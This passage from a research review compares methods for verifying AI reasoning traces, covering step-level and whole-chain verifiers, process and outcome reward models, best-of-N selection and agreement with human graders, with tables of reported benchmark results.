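*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that verifiers often confuse the step where an error is made with the step where it becomes visible. A standard step-by-step verifier checks whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. If the faulty step looks plausible, the verifier marks it correct and flags an error only when a later step exposes the problem.

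Their method, PRO, adds a check in the other direction by asking whether each step is a sound basis for the next one. It works as follows:

1. Check each step against what comes before it and against the step that follows.
2. If the first check passes but the second fails, split the two steps into smaller pieces and check again.
3. Draw up a list of up to five steps where the error might have started.
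4. Rewrite each of these steps and test whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.
5. Choose the most likely source.

The paper proves that adding the second check never delays the first flag and sometimes brings it forward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the second check adds grounds for flagging a step and removes none. The proof does not show that the earlier flag is more accurate, so evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

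Wang, Yang and colleagues compared PRO with a verifier that reads the whole trace once and names the first error, and with Graph of Verification (GoV), which checks blocks of reasoning in order. The mathematics test used 400 grade-school solutions from *ProcessBench*. The medical test used 450 traces, half of them with an injected error. Averaged over four language models, the first-error scores work out as follows:

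| Method | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the whole trace | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| GoV | 81.8 | 37.1 |
| PRO | 82.4 | 47.0 |

In both mathematics and medicine, checking the reasoning in parts located errors better than checking it in a single pass. The comparison is more reliable for medicine because the single-pass results for mathematics came from a published leaderboard. PRO's additional checks made almost no difference in mathematics, where a wrong calculation is usually visible in the step that contains it. They helped much more in medicine, where a questionable claim can support several plausible steps before anything looks wrong.

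In the medical tests, PRO correctly located the error in 37% of the corrupted traces, compared with 26% for GoV, but it accepted only 70% of the sound traces, compared with 77% for GoV. The errors were artificial, so the method may work differently on mistakes that models make naturally.

A third test used number-triangle sums, in which each result depends on earlier ones. GoV scored 99.4 and PRO 98.4 on the smallest problems, but GoV fell to 46.6 and PRO to 56.5 on the largest. This is consistent with the idea that looking ahead helps more when an error can spread further.

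In a test with one model on the mathematics traces, PRO scored 68.6 with none of its three additions and 79.1 with all three. With the forward-looking check and the splitting but not the final comparison of candidates, it scored only 57.8. The forward-looking check flags more possible errors, so the method also needs a way to decide which of them point to the source.

The paper's worked example concerns a ten-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause, steps 3 and 4 give plausible background on the immune system, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic. GoV placed the error at step 5, while PRO placed it at step 2, which matched the label. It is unclear whether the claim in step 2 led to the wrong word in step 5. If the two are separate mistakes, step 2 is still the first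 error, but the example does not show an error spreading.

### Naming the fault in a proof

A whole-chain judge can also give an error's location if it is asked to explain what is wrong. But that location can be wrong even when the verdict is right. For example, a judge might reject a flawed proof because it mistook a sound step for an error, and miss the real mistake.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) first tested whole-proof verdicts on olympiad problems. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on correct and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A strict prompt that required step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking a proof line by line may miss the overall structure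 that resolves an apparent inconsistency. The prompt was also stricter in tone, so the step-by-step format may not be the only cause.

They then looked at how the smaller models came to accept flawed proofs. gpt-oss-120B sometimes repeated the faulty argument and endorsed it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument itself and credited the proof with it. One of their remedies, Proof Repair, uses this second tendency by prompting the model to fix the proof, then reject the original if it needed fixing.

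Naik and colleagues tested whether judges were identifying the real fault in flawed proofs. They had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each of 140 proofs, using the official solution and grading rubric, and checked 15 of the descriptions by hand. They then searched for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120B to the same errors. The model found 108 of the 140 errors with the strictest prompt and all but 3 across a set of 12 prompts.

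With the same 12 prompts, gpt-oss-20B reported errors in 137 of the proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90. About 85% of the errors each model reported matched GPT-5 Mini's descriptions. Some of the others may have been real errors that GPT-5 Mini had not described.

The figure of 137 out of 140 also overstates how well this would work in practice, because an error counts as found if any of the 12 prompts finds it. Some of the prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so a user who acted on every objection would discard many of them. Naik and colleagues therefore built a different set of 12 calls for ordinary verification and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%.

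Stronger judges may instead be too strict. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 flawed ones, while the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones. Excessive strictness explained 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrong rejections. If a judge has to name the fault, a reader can at least see when an objection is about missing detail and decide whether it matters.

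### What a location is worth

An explanation of an error can also help a model correct it. Wang and colleagues had a jury examine 1,920 answers to competition problems by Nemotron 3 Super. The jury found defects in 877 of them, and the model retried those problems. It got 71.2% right when given only the numbers of the defective steps, and 76.2% when also given a description of each defect and its severity. The model received the same locations in both cases, so the five-point difference measures how much the diagnosis helped.

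Correcting the right step often still doesn't lead to a correct answer. Li and colleagues replaced one faulty step with a corrected version and let the original model continue from there. They focused on errors that the model usually repeated when asked about that step alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the repair raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 17.1% to 41.5%. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the rate rose only from 5.2% to 5.9%, because the model usually made another error later. The GPQA-Diamond gain is less certain because it is based on 41 repairs, compared with 272 for Humanity's Last Exam.

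### Section labels

DeltaBench labels which sections of a trace contain errors. These labels locate errors more precisely than one verdict on the whole trace, but less precisely than a label for every sentence.

Locating errors remains hard for models even when the units are larger. Wang and colleagues tested a jury of three gpt-oss-120B samples, which scored 82.3 on *Hard2Verify* and 61.5 on DeltaBench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and 58.4. DeltaBench's traces are longer and cover more subjects, which probably outweighs any advantage of its coarser labels.

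The labels may also penalise correct criticism. According to Chen and colleagues, DeltaBench's labels leave out errors that the trace later corrects. A judge that flags such an error has found a real mistake, but the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

Chen and colleagues needed finer labels for their system, ReasonDiag, so they split 13 DeltaBench traces into 2,030 sentences. Annotators labelled the 1,171 sentences that contained a checkable claim, including mistakes that were corrected later in the trace. The table compares ReasonDiag with GPT-5 under two prompts. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that were flagged.

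| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt for judging single sentences | 43.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5, adapted DeltaBench prompt | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| ReasonDiag | 30.6% | 80.1% |

The DeltaBench prompt almost completely failed at sentence level, even though Chen and colleagues had adapted it for that purpose. The test covered only 13 traces, but it suggests that a judge designed for sections can't simply be switched to judging sentences. None of the methods was precise enough to use without a human check. About 70% of ReasonDiag's flags were false alarms, and 44% of those false alarms came from error propagation, where the system misjudged an early step and then rejected the steps that depended on it.

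### Diagnosing a long trace by hand

Chen and colleagues began work on ReasonDiag, a visual tool for people who read traces, by asking nine experienced users what they needed. To find errors, some started with the model's plan, some with key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. Many found the traces too long and badly organised. Several lost track of which premises supported which conclusions when the model revised earlier work or jumped between ideas. Participants relied on web searches and their own knowledge to check claims, and wanted a tool that would flag suspicious steps.

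Besides listing wrong steps, ReasonDiag links each step to its premises, marks the steps that depend on an error, and shows the evidence for each objection, because a list alone would meet only part of this need. It favours recall over precision because a user can dismiss a false alarm after checking one step, but has to search the whole trace for an error the system missed.

Sixteen people then used the tool to judge whether traces were correct, find the errors and explain their causes. One of them, a mathematics student, examined a 97-step calculation. She started from the final answer, which the tool had marked as depending on an error, and followed the links back to the source, where the model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands column but had not reduced that digit. PRO is meant to automate this search for an error's origin.

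Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging correctness. They liked it, but Chen and colleagues report no comparison of participants' accuracy or speed with and without the tool. Participants still found it harder to identify an error's cause than its location. They could diagnose a factual error at once when the tool showed contradicting evidence, but they had to reconstruct the argument themselves to diagnose a subtle logical error. Some asked for suggested corrections and for labels that distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence.

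## Which score picks out more correct answers?

Choosing a correct answer demands less of an evaluator than finding an error. In best-of-N selection, the evaluator's choice counts as fully correct if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

### Ranking solutions and predicting correctness

Researchers use two kinds of test. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of questions on which the top-scored solution is correct. In prediction tests, the evaluator judges each trace separately, accepting those that score above a threshold, usually 0.5, and researchers compare its verdicts with the outcome labels.

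An evaluator can be good at predicting whether individual solutions are correct but bad at selecting a correct one from several. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to an easy question, nine of them right, and ten to a hard question, only one of them right. Evaluator A gives the easy question's right solutions 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90, and gives the hard question's right solution 0.30 and the wrong ones 0.20. Evaluator B gives 0.9 to every solution to the easy question and 0.1 to every solution to the hard one. At a threshold of 0.5, both accept all the easy solutions and reject all the hard ones, so both get 18 of 20 verdicts right. But choosing the highest-scoring solution under A gives a correct answer to both questions, while B's scores are tied within each question, so the choice is random and correct half the time on average. B's scores help with prediction because they differ between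 the easy and hard questions, but selection requires different scores for solutions to the same question.

A larger N also gives the evaluator more chances to score a wrong solution highest. If each wrong solution has an independent 1% chance of outscoring every correct one, the chance of picking a wrong solution is 15% with 16 wrong solutions and almost 100% with 1,000. But more samples also make it more likely that at least one solution is correct, so accuracy can rise at first and then fall. Accuracy cannot exceed pass@N, the share of questions with at least one correct solution among the N. The usual baseline is majority voting, which needs no evaluator.

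### The early lead of step scores

The best-known result in favour of step scores is from 2023, when Lightman and colleagues ran the best-of-1,860 test mentioned earlier on 500 MATH problems, using solutions from a model based on GPT-4. Their PRM chose a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for their ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead over the ORM, equal to 29 problems, widened as N increased. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores was not noticeably better than using the PRM alone.

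That comparison mixed the type of label with the choice of training data, since the ORM learned from a larger random sample and the PRM mostly from convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with much smaller models, whose pretraining took about 200 times less computation. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

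- The large PRM labelled each step.
- The large PRM gave each whole solution one label.
- A program checked the final answer.

When the resulting reward models chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels picked correct answers most often at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked noticeably better than answer checks, which count a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

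Either ORM could be defended as the fair baseline. Answer checking is the purer form of outcome supervision, but Lightman and colleagues suspect that MATH exaggerates its main weakness, accepting solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They consider the ORM trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline, but leave the judgement to readers. The PRM beats both ORMs, though by different margins. One could object to their preference because the large PRM could supply good whole-solution labels only after people had labelled steps for it.

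The PRM also kept its lead on recent exams unlike its training problems. These were three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions. The evaluators chose among 100 solutions to each problem.

| Exam | Problems | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
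| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

On all three AP exams, the PRM came first and the ORM did worse than majority voting. The samples are small, however, and a single calculus problem changes the score by 2.2 points.

A year later, step labels transferred less well. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained PRMs with Monte Carlo step labels for mathematics and only outcome labels for everything else. When choosing among 64 solutions, the PRMs consistently beat ORMs on MATH problems. The 9-billion-parameter PRM also beat the ORM on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but lost on the GPQA science questions, while the 32-billion-parameter PRM did the reverse. Hou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning against a reward model improved accuracy much less than best-of-N selection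 with one, so a reward model that selects answers well is not necessarily as useful for training.

### Four reward models in mathematics

Both studies used discriminative reward models. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues added generative ones, training discriminative and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs from the same pretrained models. For mathematics, these pretrained models had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the training data came from PRM800K. The evaluators chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH question.

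Among the discriminative models, the PRM again beat the ORM, and the smaller ORM did worse than majority voting. But both generative models beat both discriminative ones, and the generative ORM slightly outperformed the generative PRM. The advantage of step scores in mathematics therefore disappeared once the evaluators wrote critiques.

The mathematics ORMs learned from the strict labels described earlier, so the test resembles the baseline that Lightman and colleagues preferred. For the same reason, training solutions that reached the right answer by luck can't explain why the discriminative ORM did worse.

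### Four reward models across 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. They trained on 5,750 questions, tested on another 2,063, and used a 14-billion-parameter backbone for all four evaluators. Five models of different sizes wrote the solutions. The table gives accuracy when choosing among 16 solutions. The discriminative PRM rated each solution by its lowest step score.

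| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
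| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% |

The generative ORM beat the next best evaluator by 2 to 5 points in every row. A single solution was correct 53.2% of the time on average, and perfect selection would have raised this by 30.3 points, to 83.5%. The generative ORM achieved 53% of that gain, and the other three evaluators each achieved about 41%.

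The two discriminative models were practically tied. Both barely improved on majority voting with the strongest generator, Llama-3.1-70B. The discriminative ORM's accuracy with that generator fell from 72.5% to 72.2% when the number of solutions rose from 8 to 16. This is a small example of how extra candidates give an evaluator more chances to overrate a wrong one.

Lee and colleagues describe the generative PRM as uncompetitive, which is fair when N, the number of solutions to choose from, is small. At N = 4, it scored below both discriminative models for every generator and averaged 60.9%, against 62.5% for the discriminative ORM and 62.1% for the discriminative PRM. At N = 16, it had caught up with them on average and beat both on solutions from Gemma and the larger Llama, but it always remained well below the generative ORM.

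The models ranked differently at predicting whether an answer was correct than at choosing among answers. At a threshold of 0.5, both ORMs had higher F1 scores than both PRMs, even though the discriminative ORM and PRM tied at choosing answers. This is probably partly because the PRMs score a solution by its lowest step score, which can push good solutions below 0.5 without changing their order.

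### What the generative ORM does with the steps

The generative ORM is prompted to grade a solution after "verifying correctness step by step", and its critiques begin that way, so its success does not mean that checking steps is pointless. In one training example about whether a shopper has a legal duty to warn a stranger of danger, the critique goes through the solution's reasons for rejecting each option and addresses a doubt about whether some jurisdictions impose such a duty before giving a single "Yes".

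The generative PRM also writes critiques, so the comparison mostly tests whether fixed verdicts on individual steps improve the final choice. On these questions, they made it worse. An ORM can score a chain highly despite a doubtful step if later steps suggest that the step doesn't matter.

Writing critiques also helped when training data were scarce. Lee and colleagues trained separate evaluators on each of the 14 subjects and compared them with evaluators trained on all 14. Training on a single subject lowered accuracy a lot for the discriminative models, slightly more so for the discriminative ORM, and little or not at all for the generative models. As expected, the discriminative ORM needs many traces, since it gets only one label from each.

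The evaluators trained on MMLU-Pro were also tested on three new benchmarks. The generative ORM was best on GPQA-Diamond. On MedQA, which covers medicine, and LEXam, which covers law, both generative evaluators clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions by SmolLM3 and roughly tied with it on solutions by Gemma. The medical and legal tests used only those two generators because the others did worse than random guessing.

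### Noisy step labels

Label quality may be one reason the PRMs performed less well outside mathematics. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled those in MMLU-Pro. The outcome labels came from comparing answers with a reference, so the ORMs had nearly perfect labels for the task on which they were tested. A long trace also has many step labels but only one outcome label, so step labelling has more chances for error.

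To measure the effect of label noise, Lee and colleagues corrupted the human labels in PRM800K. They varied both the share of training examples affected and the chance of flipping each step label within them, then tested how well the PRMs predicted correct answers on GSM8K. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to this noise, while the generative PRM was much more robust. Lee and colleagues suggest that random noise may regularise the generative model, discouraging it from fitting the training data too closely. If they added the noise before filtering the critiques, the filter could also have helped, because a sound critique would disagree with a flipped label and drop out of the training set.

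This test has limited relevance to the main result because it uses easy mathematics problems, measures prediction instead of selection, and flips labels at random. A language model that labels law or chemistry steps is more likely to repeat the same kind of mistake, which a PRM can learn.

A more direct test replaced about 60% of the MMLU-Pro step labels with new ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash. On solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the discriminative PRM's best-of-16 accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM in the same experiment. The tie between these two models may therefore depend on label quality. But the gain is small compared with the half-point change in the PRM's accuracy from changing one training setting, and the generative ORM reached 70.0%.

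### Long examples lost to filtering

The generative PRM tolerated label noise in mathematics, so Lee and colleagues looked for another cause of its decline outside mathematics. They blame the filter on its training critiques, which removes long traces more often than short ones. They measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance between training and test traces. For trace lengths, this is the smallest average change, in steps, that would make the two distributions match.

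| Training set | Mathematics | All 14 subjects | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2.76 | 0.20 | 1.23 |
| Generative ORM | 2.43 | 0.53 | 3.61 |
| Generative PRM | 1.60 | 3.08 | 12.74 |

In mathematics, filtering happened to bring the training lengths closer to the test lengths, especially for the PRM, but across the 14 subjects it moved them further apart. In engineering, the worst case, the filter kept only 13.5% of the PRM's examples, compared with 37.0% of the ORM's. Overall, it also left the PRM with far fewer critiques to learn from, 94,156 against 171,780.

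Loosening the filter let more long traces through and reduced the overall distance from 3.08 to 2.00, but best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. At that rate, reducing the distance to the ORM's 0.53 would bring the PRM to about 65.6%, still more than four points behind the ORM. This rough extrapolation suggests that the missing long examples explain only a small part of the gap. New step labels from Gemini raised the share of surviving examples from 28% to 44% but did not reduce the length mismatch, and accuracy again reached 64.8%. The requirement to give a verdict at every step remains a plausible cause, since neither change removed it.

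### How far the four-way result reaches

The comparison between mathematics and the other subjects is confounded because the outcome labels also differed. The mathematics ORMs were trained to predict whether every step was sound, while the MMLU-Pro ORMs were trained to predict whether the final answer was right, which is what best-of-N measures. This difference may explain some of the discriminative ORM's improvement relative to the PRM. Testing this would require training ORMs on both kinds of label within one subject.

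Lee and colleagues point out other limits. They trained with LoRA adapters, which adjust only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights might change the results, although they expect the broad pattern to hold. They did not train any evaluator by reinforcement learning or give it tools such as a calculator. In mathematics, they selected among solutions from only one generator.

The main finding held in several checks. The pattern across subjects was the same with two 8-billion-parameter backbones, and changing the learning rate or adapter size barely helped the PRMs. The generative ORM leads, but its scoring is much slower, as described earlier.

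### Step scores that also learn from outcomes

The four-way comparison treats step labels and outcome labels as alternatives, but a PRM can train on both. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, report a method, RSP, that does this and allows for corrected errors. After each step, the reasoning is in one of two states: valid, or containing an unresolved error. The model estimates a break probability a_t, the chance that step t spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability b_t, the chance that it fixes an existing error. If p_t is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

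p_t = p_{t−1} × (1 − a_t) + (1 − p_{t−1}) × b_t, starting from p_0 = 1.

Suppose step 2 in the pens trace has a break probability of 0.9, step 4 has a repair probability of 0.9, and the other probabilities are close to zero. The five scores are then about 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.91 and 0.91. The low scores at steps 2 and 3 show where the error lasted, and the final score is high enough to accept the solution.

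Step labels train the score at each labelled step, while an outcome label trains only the last score. Because the last score depends on all the earlier probabilities, the outcome label adjusts those too. In the pens trace, the gradient from the correct answer raises the repair probability at step 4 nine times as strongly as it lowers the break probability at step 2. The outcome label therefore affects how the correction is scored much more than how the mistake is scored. This matters because PRM800K's labels usually stop at the first error, so they contain little direct evidence about repairs.

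Gan and colleagues used only 20% of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. RSP consistently beat the other PRMs they tested at selecting answers, and it outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 5.6% on average in beam search. Beam search scores unfinished solutions and extends only the most promising ones, so it needs an evaluator that can judge partial solutions, which an ordinary ORM does not learn to do. The comparison did not include a generative ORM, so it doesn't contradict the generative ORM's lead on complete solutions.

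### Reading the candidates together

All these evaluators score one solution at a time. A language-model judge can instead read every candidate in one prompt and compare them. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes such a system, built for a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

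The system generates up to 29 candidates with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which work from text, from images or by writing code. Three GPT-5.2 judges each read all the traces (about 30,000 to 80,000 tokens) and name a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one. The two answers with the most points become the guesses.

Land analysed 167 test grids from the public evaluation set, and at least one candidate was correct on 144 of them. Excluding answers that the judges composed themselves, the judges solved 7 more grids than majority voting, which used the two most common answers as its guesses (the reported totals imply 127 against 120). In all 7 cases, the correct answer was not the most common one. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, 8 agreed on another, and only one was right. The candidates agreed on the main rule but differed over what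 happens at the edge of the grid, so the judges used the two guesses to cover both possibilities.

Judging made up 13% of the total cost, a fairly low price for those 7 grids. The judges could also combine ideas from several candidates into a new answer, which solved one more grid that every candidate had failed.

The study is weaker evidence about how to score traces. Land presents the gain as a comparison between holistic judging and scoring candidates separately, but measures it against majority voting, which doesn't use the reasoning. During development, Land tried a judge that scored each candidate's logic, but dropped it because a logical trace could still fit the examples and miss the rule. Land reports no figures for that judge, and no test on the same candidates with a reward model, pairwise comparisons, or a judge that sees only the answers. The gain could come from reading the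 traces, from comparing the answers side by side, or from using a strong model as the judge. The result also comes from a single run, in which every judge saw the candidates in the same order.

The majority still swayed the judges when they read everything together. They missed a correct candidate on 17 grids. In one puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that blocked it. A few of the 29 candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded them as outliers because most had converged on the simpler rule.

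## Which score agrees better with human judges?

Neither step-level nor whole-chain scoring consistently agrees better with human judges. The result depends on what the labels measure and how much of the trace the evaluator reads, and the judges often disagree with each other. Researchers compare evaluators' verdicts with people's because a reference answer can show whether an evaluator picked the right solution, but not whether the reasoning behind that solution was sound.

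### Correcting for chance

Suppose two people label the same 100 steps. Each marks five as wrong, and they have two of those in common. They agree on 94 steps, 92 right and 2 wrong. Two people who each picked five steps at random would agree almost as often, on 90.5% of steps on average (0.95 × 0.95 for "right" plus 0.05 × 0.05 for "wrong").

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

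κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each person had marked half the steps as wrong, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. A judge that approved all 100 steps would agree with either person 95% of the time, more often than the two people agree with each other, but its kappa would be 0.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In this example it is also about 0.37. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. On a five-point scale, it can also treat a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5.

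When wrong steps are rare, both statistics depend on very few labels. If the two people had agreed on four of their five wrong steps instead of two, raw agreement would rise only from 94% to 98%, but kappa would double to 0.79.

### An early attempt

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, December 2022) was one of the first attempts to check automatic trace scores against human judgments. It proposed 18 scores built from small language models. Some compare the meaning of each step with the question, some check for contradictions, and others measure fluency. Five expert annotators rated chains written mostly by GPT-3, both as a whole and step by step.

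The study measured agreement with Somers' D, which is calculated over all pairs of chains in which one contains a given error and the other does not. D is the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The best ROSCOE score on each of five datasets had a D between 0.54 and 0.82. On GSM8K it was 0.64, which means about 82% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. For errors the researchers inserted, the best scores had a D between 0.79 and 1.00. All these figures overstate typical agreement, because each is the highest across several scores and error types.

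ROSCOE also allows a rough comparison between levels, because one family of its scores compares individual steps and words and another mostly compares whole texts. Which family agreed better with human judges depended on the text encoder. With the researchers' own encoder, the whole-text family did better on all five datasets. With one off-the-shelf encoder, the step-and-word family was clearly ahead on one dataset and the two families were close on the other four. With another, the whole-text family was ahead on four of the five.

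### Reading only the earlier steps

Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, tested whether a language-model judge agrees better with experts when it can't see later steps. Their method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), gives the judge only the question, the step to be judged and the steps before it, while the baseline judge can read the whole trace. Both judges label every step, so the study tests how much of the trace a judge should read and doesn't compare step-level scores with whole-chain scores.

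The test used 100 solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems, half of them flawed. Six experts in mathematics teaching, three for each set, labelled every step for relevance and coherence. A step is relevant if it is grounded in the question and contributes something the solution needs. It is coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it, which is closer to what Lee and Hockenmaier call validity than to their narrower definition of coherence. The correctness labels came from earlier datasets.

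Since most steps have good labels, Do and colleagues report macro-F1 as well as accuracy. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for each label, and like balanced F1 it penalises a judge that approves nearly everything. Averaged over the seven judge models, the results are:

| Label and problem set | Accuracy, whole trace | Accuracy, earlier steps only | Macro-F1, whole trace | Macro-F1, earlier steps only |
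|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, GSM8K | 87.3% | 88.0% | 64.8% | 68.2% |
| Relevance, MATH | 83.0% | 84.9% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| Coherence, GSM8K | 88.0% | 88.4% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Coherence, MATH | 81.7% | 84.1% | 63.1% | 66.7% |
| Correctness, GSM8K | 70.9% | 90.7% | 62.5% | 72.6% |
| Correctness, MATH | 73.5% | 90.7% | 68.5% | 76.1% |

Hiding later steps greatly improved agreement on correctness. The average gains on relevance and coherence were small, and some judges got worse. With GPT-4o as the judge on MATH problems, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 92.2% for correctness but fell from 83.8% to 83.6% for coherence. The smallest models gained the most overall.

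Do and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an earlier decision by how things turned out. A judge given the whole pens trace might let the subtraction error in step 2 pass because step 4 corrects it and the answer is 31. A judge given the trace only up to step 2 can't take the later correction into account.

The results only partly support this explanation. If later steps make earlier ones look better than they are, coherence should suffer at least as much as correctness, but it barely changed. The baseline also used best-of-N prompting with N = 8, so the two methods may differ in more than what the judge reads. Judging one step at a time could also be easier for a small model than keeping track of a whole solution, regardless of any hindsight effect. Later steps can also help a judge locate errors, as in the medical traces discussed earlier.

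The correctness figures also have a problem. If accuracy and macro-F1 are both calculated over all the steps at once, together they limit what share of the steps could have been labelled incorrect. For GPT-4o on MATH problems, that share must be at least 24% based on the baseline's figures, but no more than about 16% based on CaSE's. The two methods therefore seem to have been scored on different labels or in different ways. For example, one comparison could have counted every step after the first error as wrong while the other did not. The relevance and coherence figures for the same judge show no such conflict, so the small gains there are easier to trust than the large gain in correctness.

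The expert labels did contain information that correctness labels miss. Among GSM8K solutions with at least one wrong step, those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Only about 50 solutions had a wrong step, so each percentage is probably based on 20 to 30 solutions. The difference may be because a mistake in an otherwise orderly solution is easier to recover from or less likely to affect the answer.

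Do and colleagues also used CaSE to choose training data, keeping 1,000 solutions whose steps were all relevant and coherent. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them solved 36.7% of test problems, compared with 30.0% for one trained on 1,000 solutions that other researchers picked from the same pool by difficulty, diversity and quality. The CaSE-trained model's traces also scored higher on relevance and coherence, but those scores came from CaSE, so they are not independent evidence that people would prefer the traces.

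### Judging a phone agent's whole run

In a June 2026 study of phone agents, a judge that saw the full run agreed better with human graders than one that saw each screenshot separately. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as finding a restaurant and booking a table. Each task has about eight criteria on average. One judge read the full run, including every screenshot and action. The other judged each screenshot separately, along with the agent's action and stated reasoning at that point, and a criterion counted as met if any screenshot seemed to satisfy it. GPT-5.4 Mini was the judge in the main comparison. Four people graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, covering 1,094 criteria.

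| Agreement with people | Whole-run judge | Per-screenshot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, accuracy | 89% | 80% |
| Task success, kappa | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Individual criteria, accuracy | 86% | 81% |
| Individual criteria, kappa | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Criteria wrongly counted as met | 79 | 188 |

These judges assessed actions on a screen rather than chains of reasoning, but the result still illustrates a risk of combining narrow judgements. The per-screenshot judge gave credit for a criterion if it accepted it on any one screenshot. If it wrongly accepted a criterion on 1% of screenshots, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly give credit in 29% of 34-step runs, the average length for this agent. The minimum rule has the opposite problem, because a false alarm on one step can lower the score of the whole chain.

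The per-screenshot judge missed fewer criteria that the agent had met: its reported accuracy implies about 20 misses, compared with 69 for the whole-run judge. A stricter rule for combining the screenshots might therefore have narrowed the gap. Jang and colleagues didn't test one, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading one screenshot at a time from that of the rule.

The choice of judge model mattered more than the design. When five other models judged the whole runs, kappa for task success ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. The full-size GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa, wrongly failing 27 runs and wrongly passing only one. Agreement was also lower on runs by other agents, with kappas of 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini, but each of these comes from only 32 runs.

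The whole-run judge made no errors on criteria about taps and swipes, but it disagreed with people on about 15% of the criteria about what the agent reported. Jang and colleagues point out that criteria about reporting leave people more room for interpretation. Each person graded a different set of runs, so we can't tell from the study how often two people would have disagreed about the same run.

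### Splitting an answer into claims

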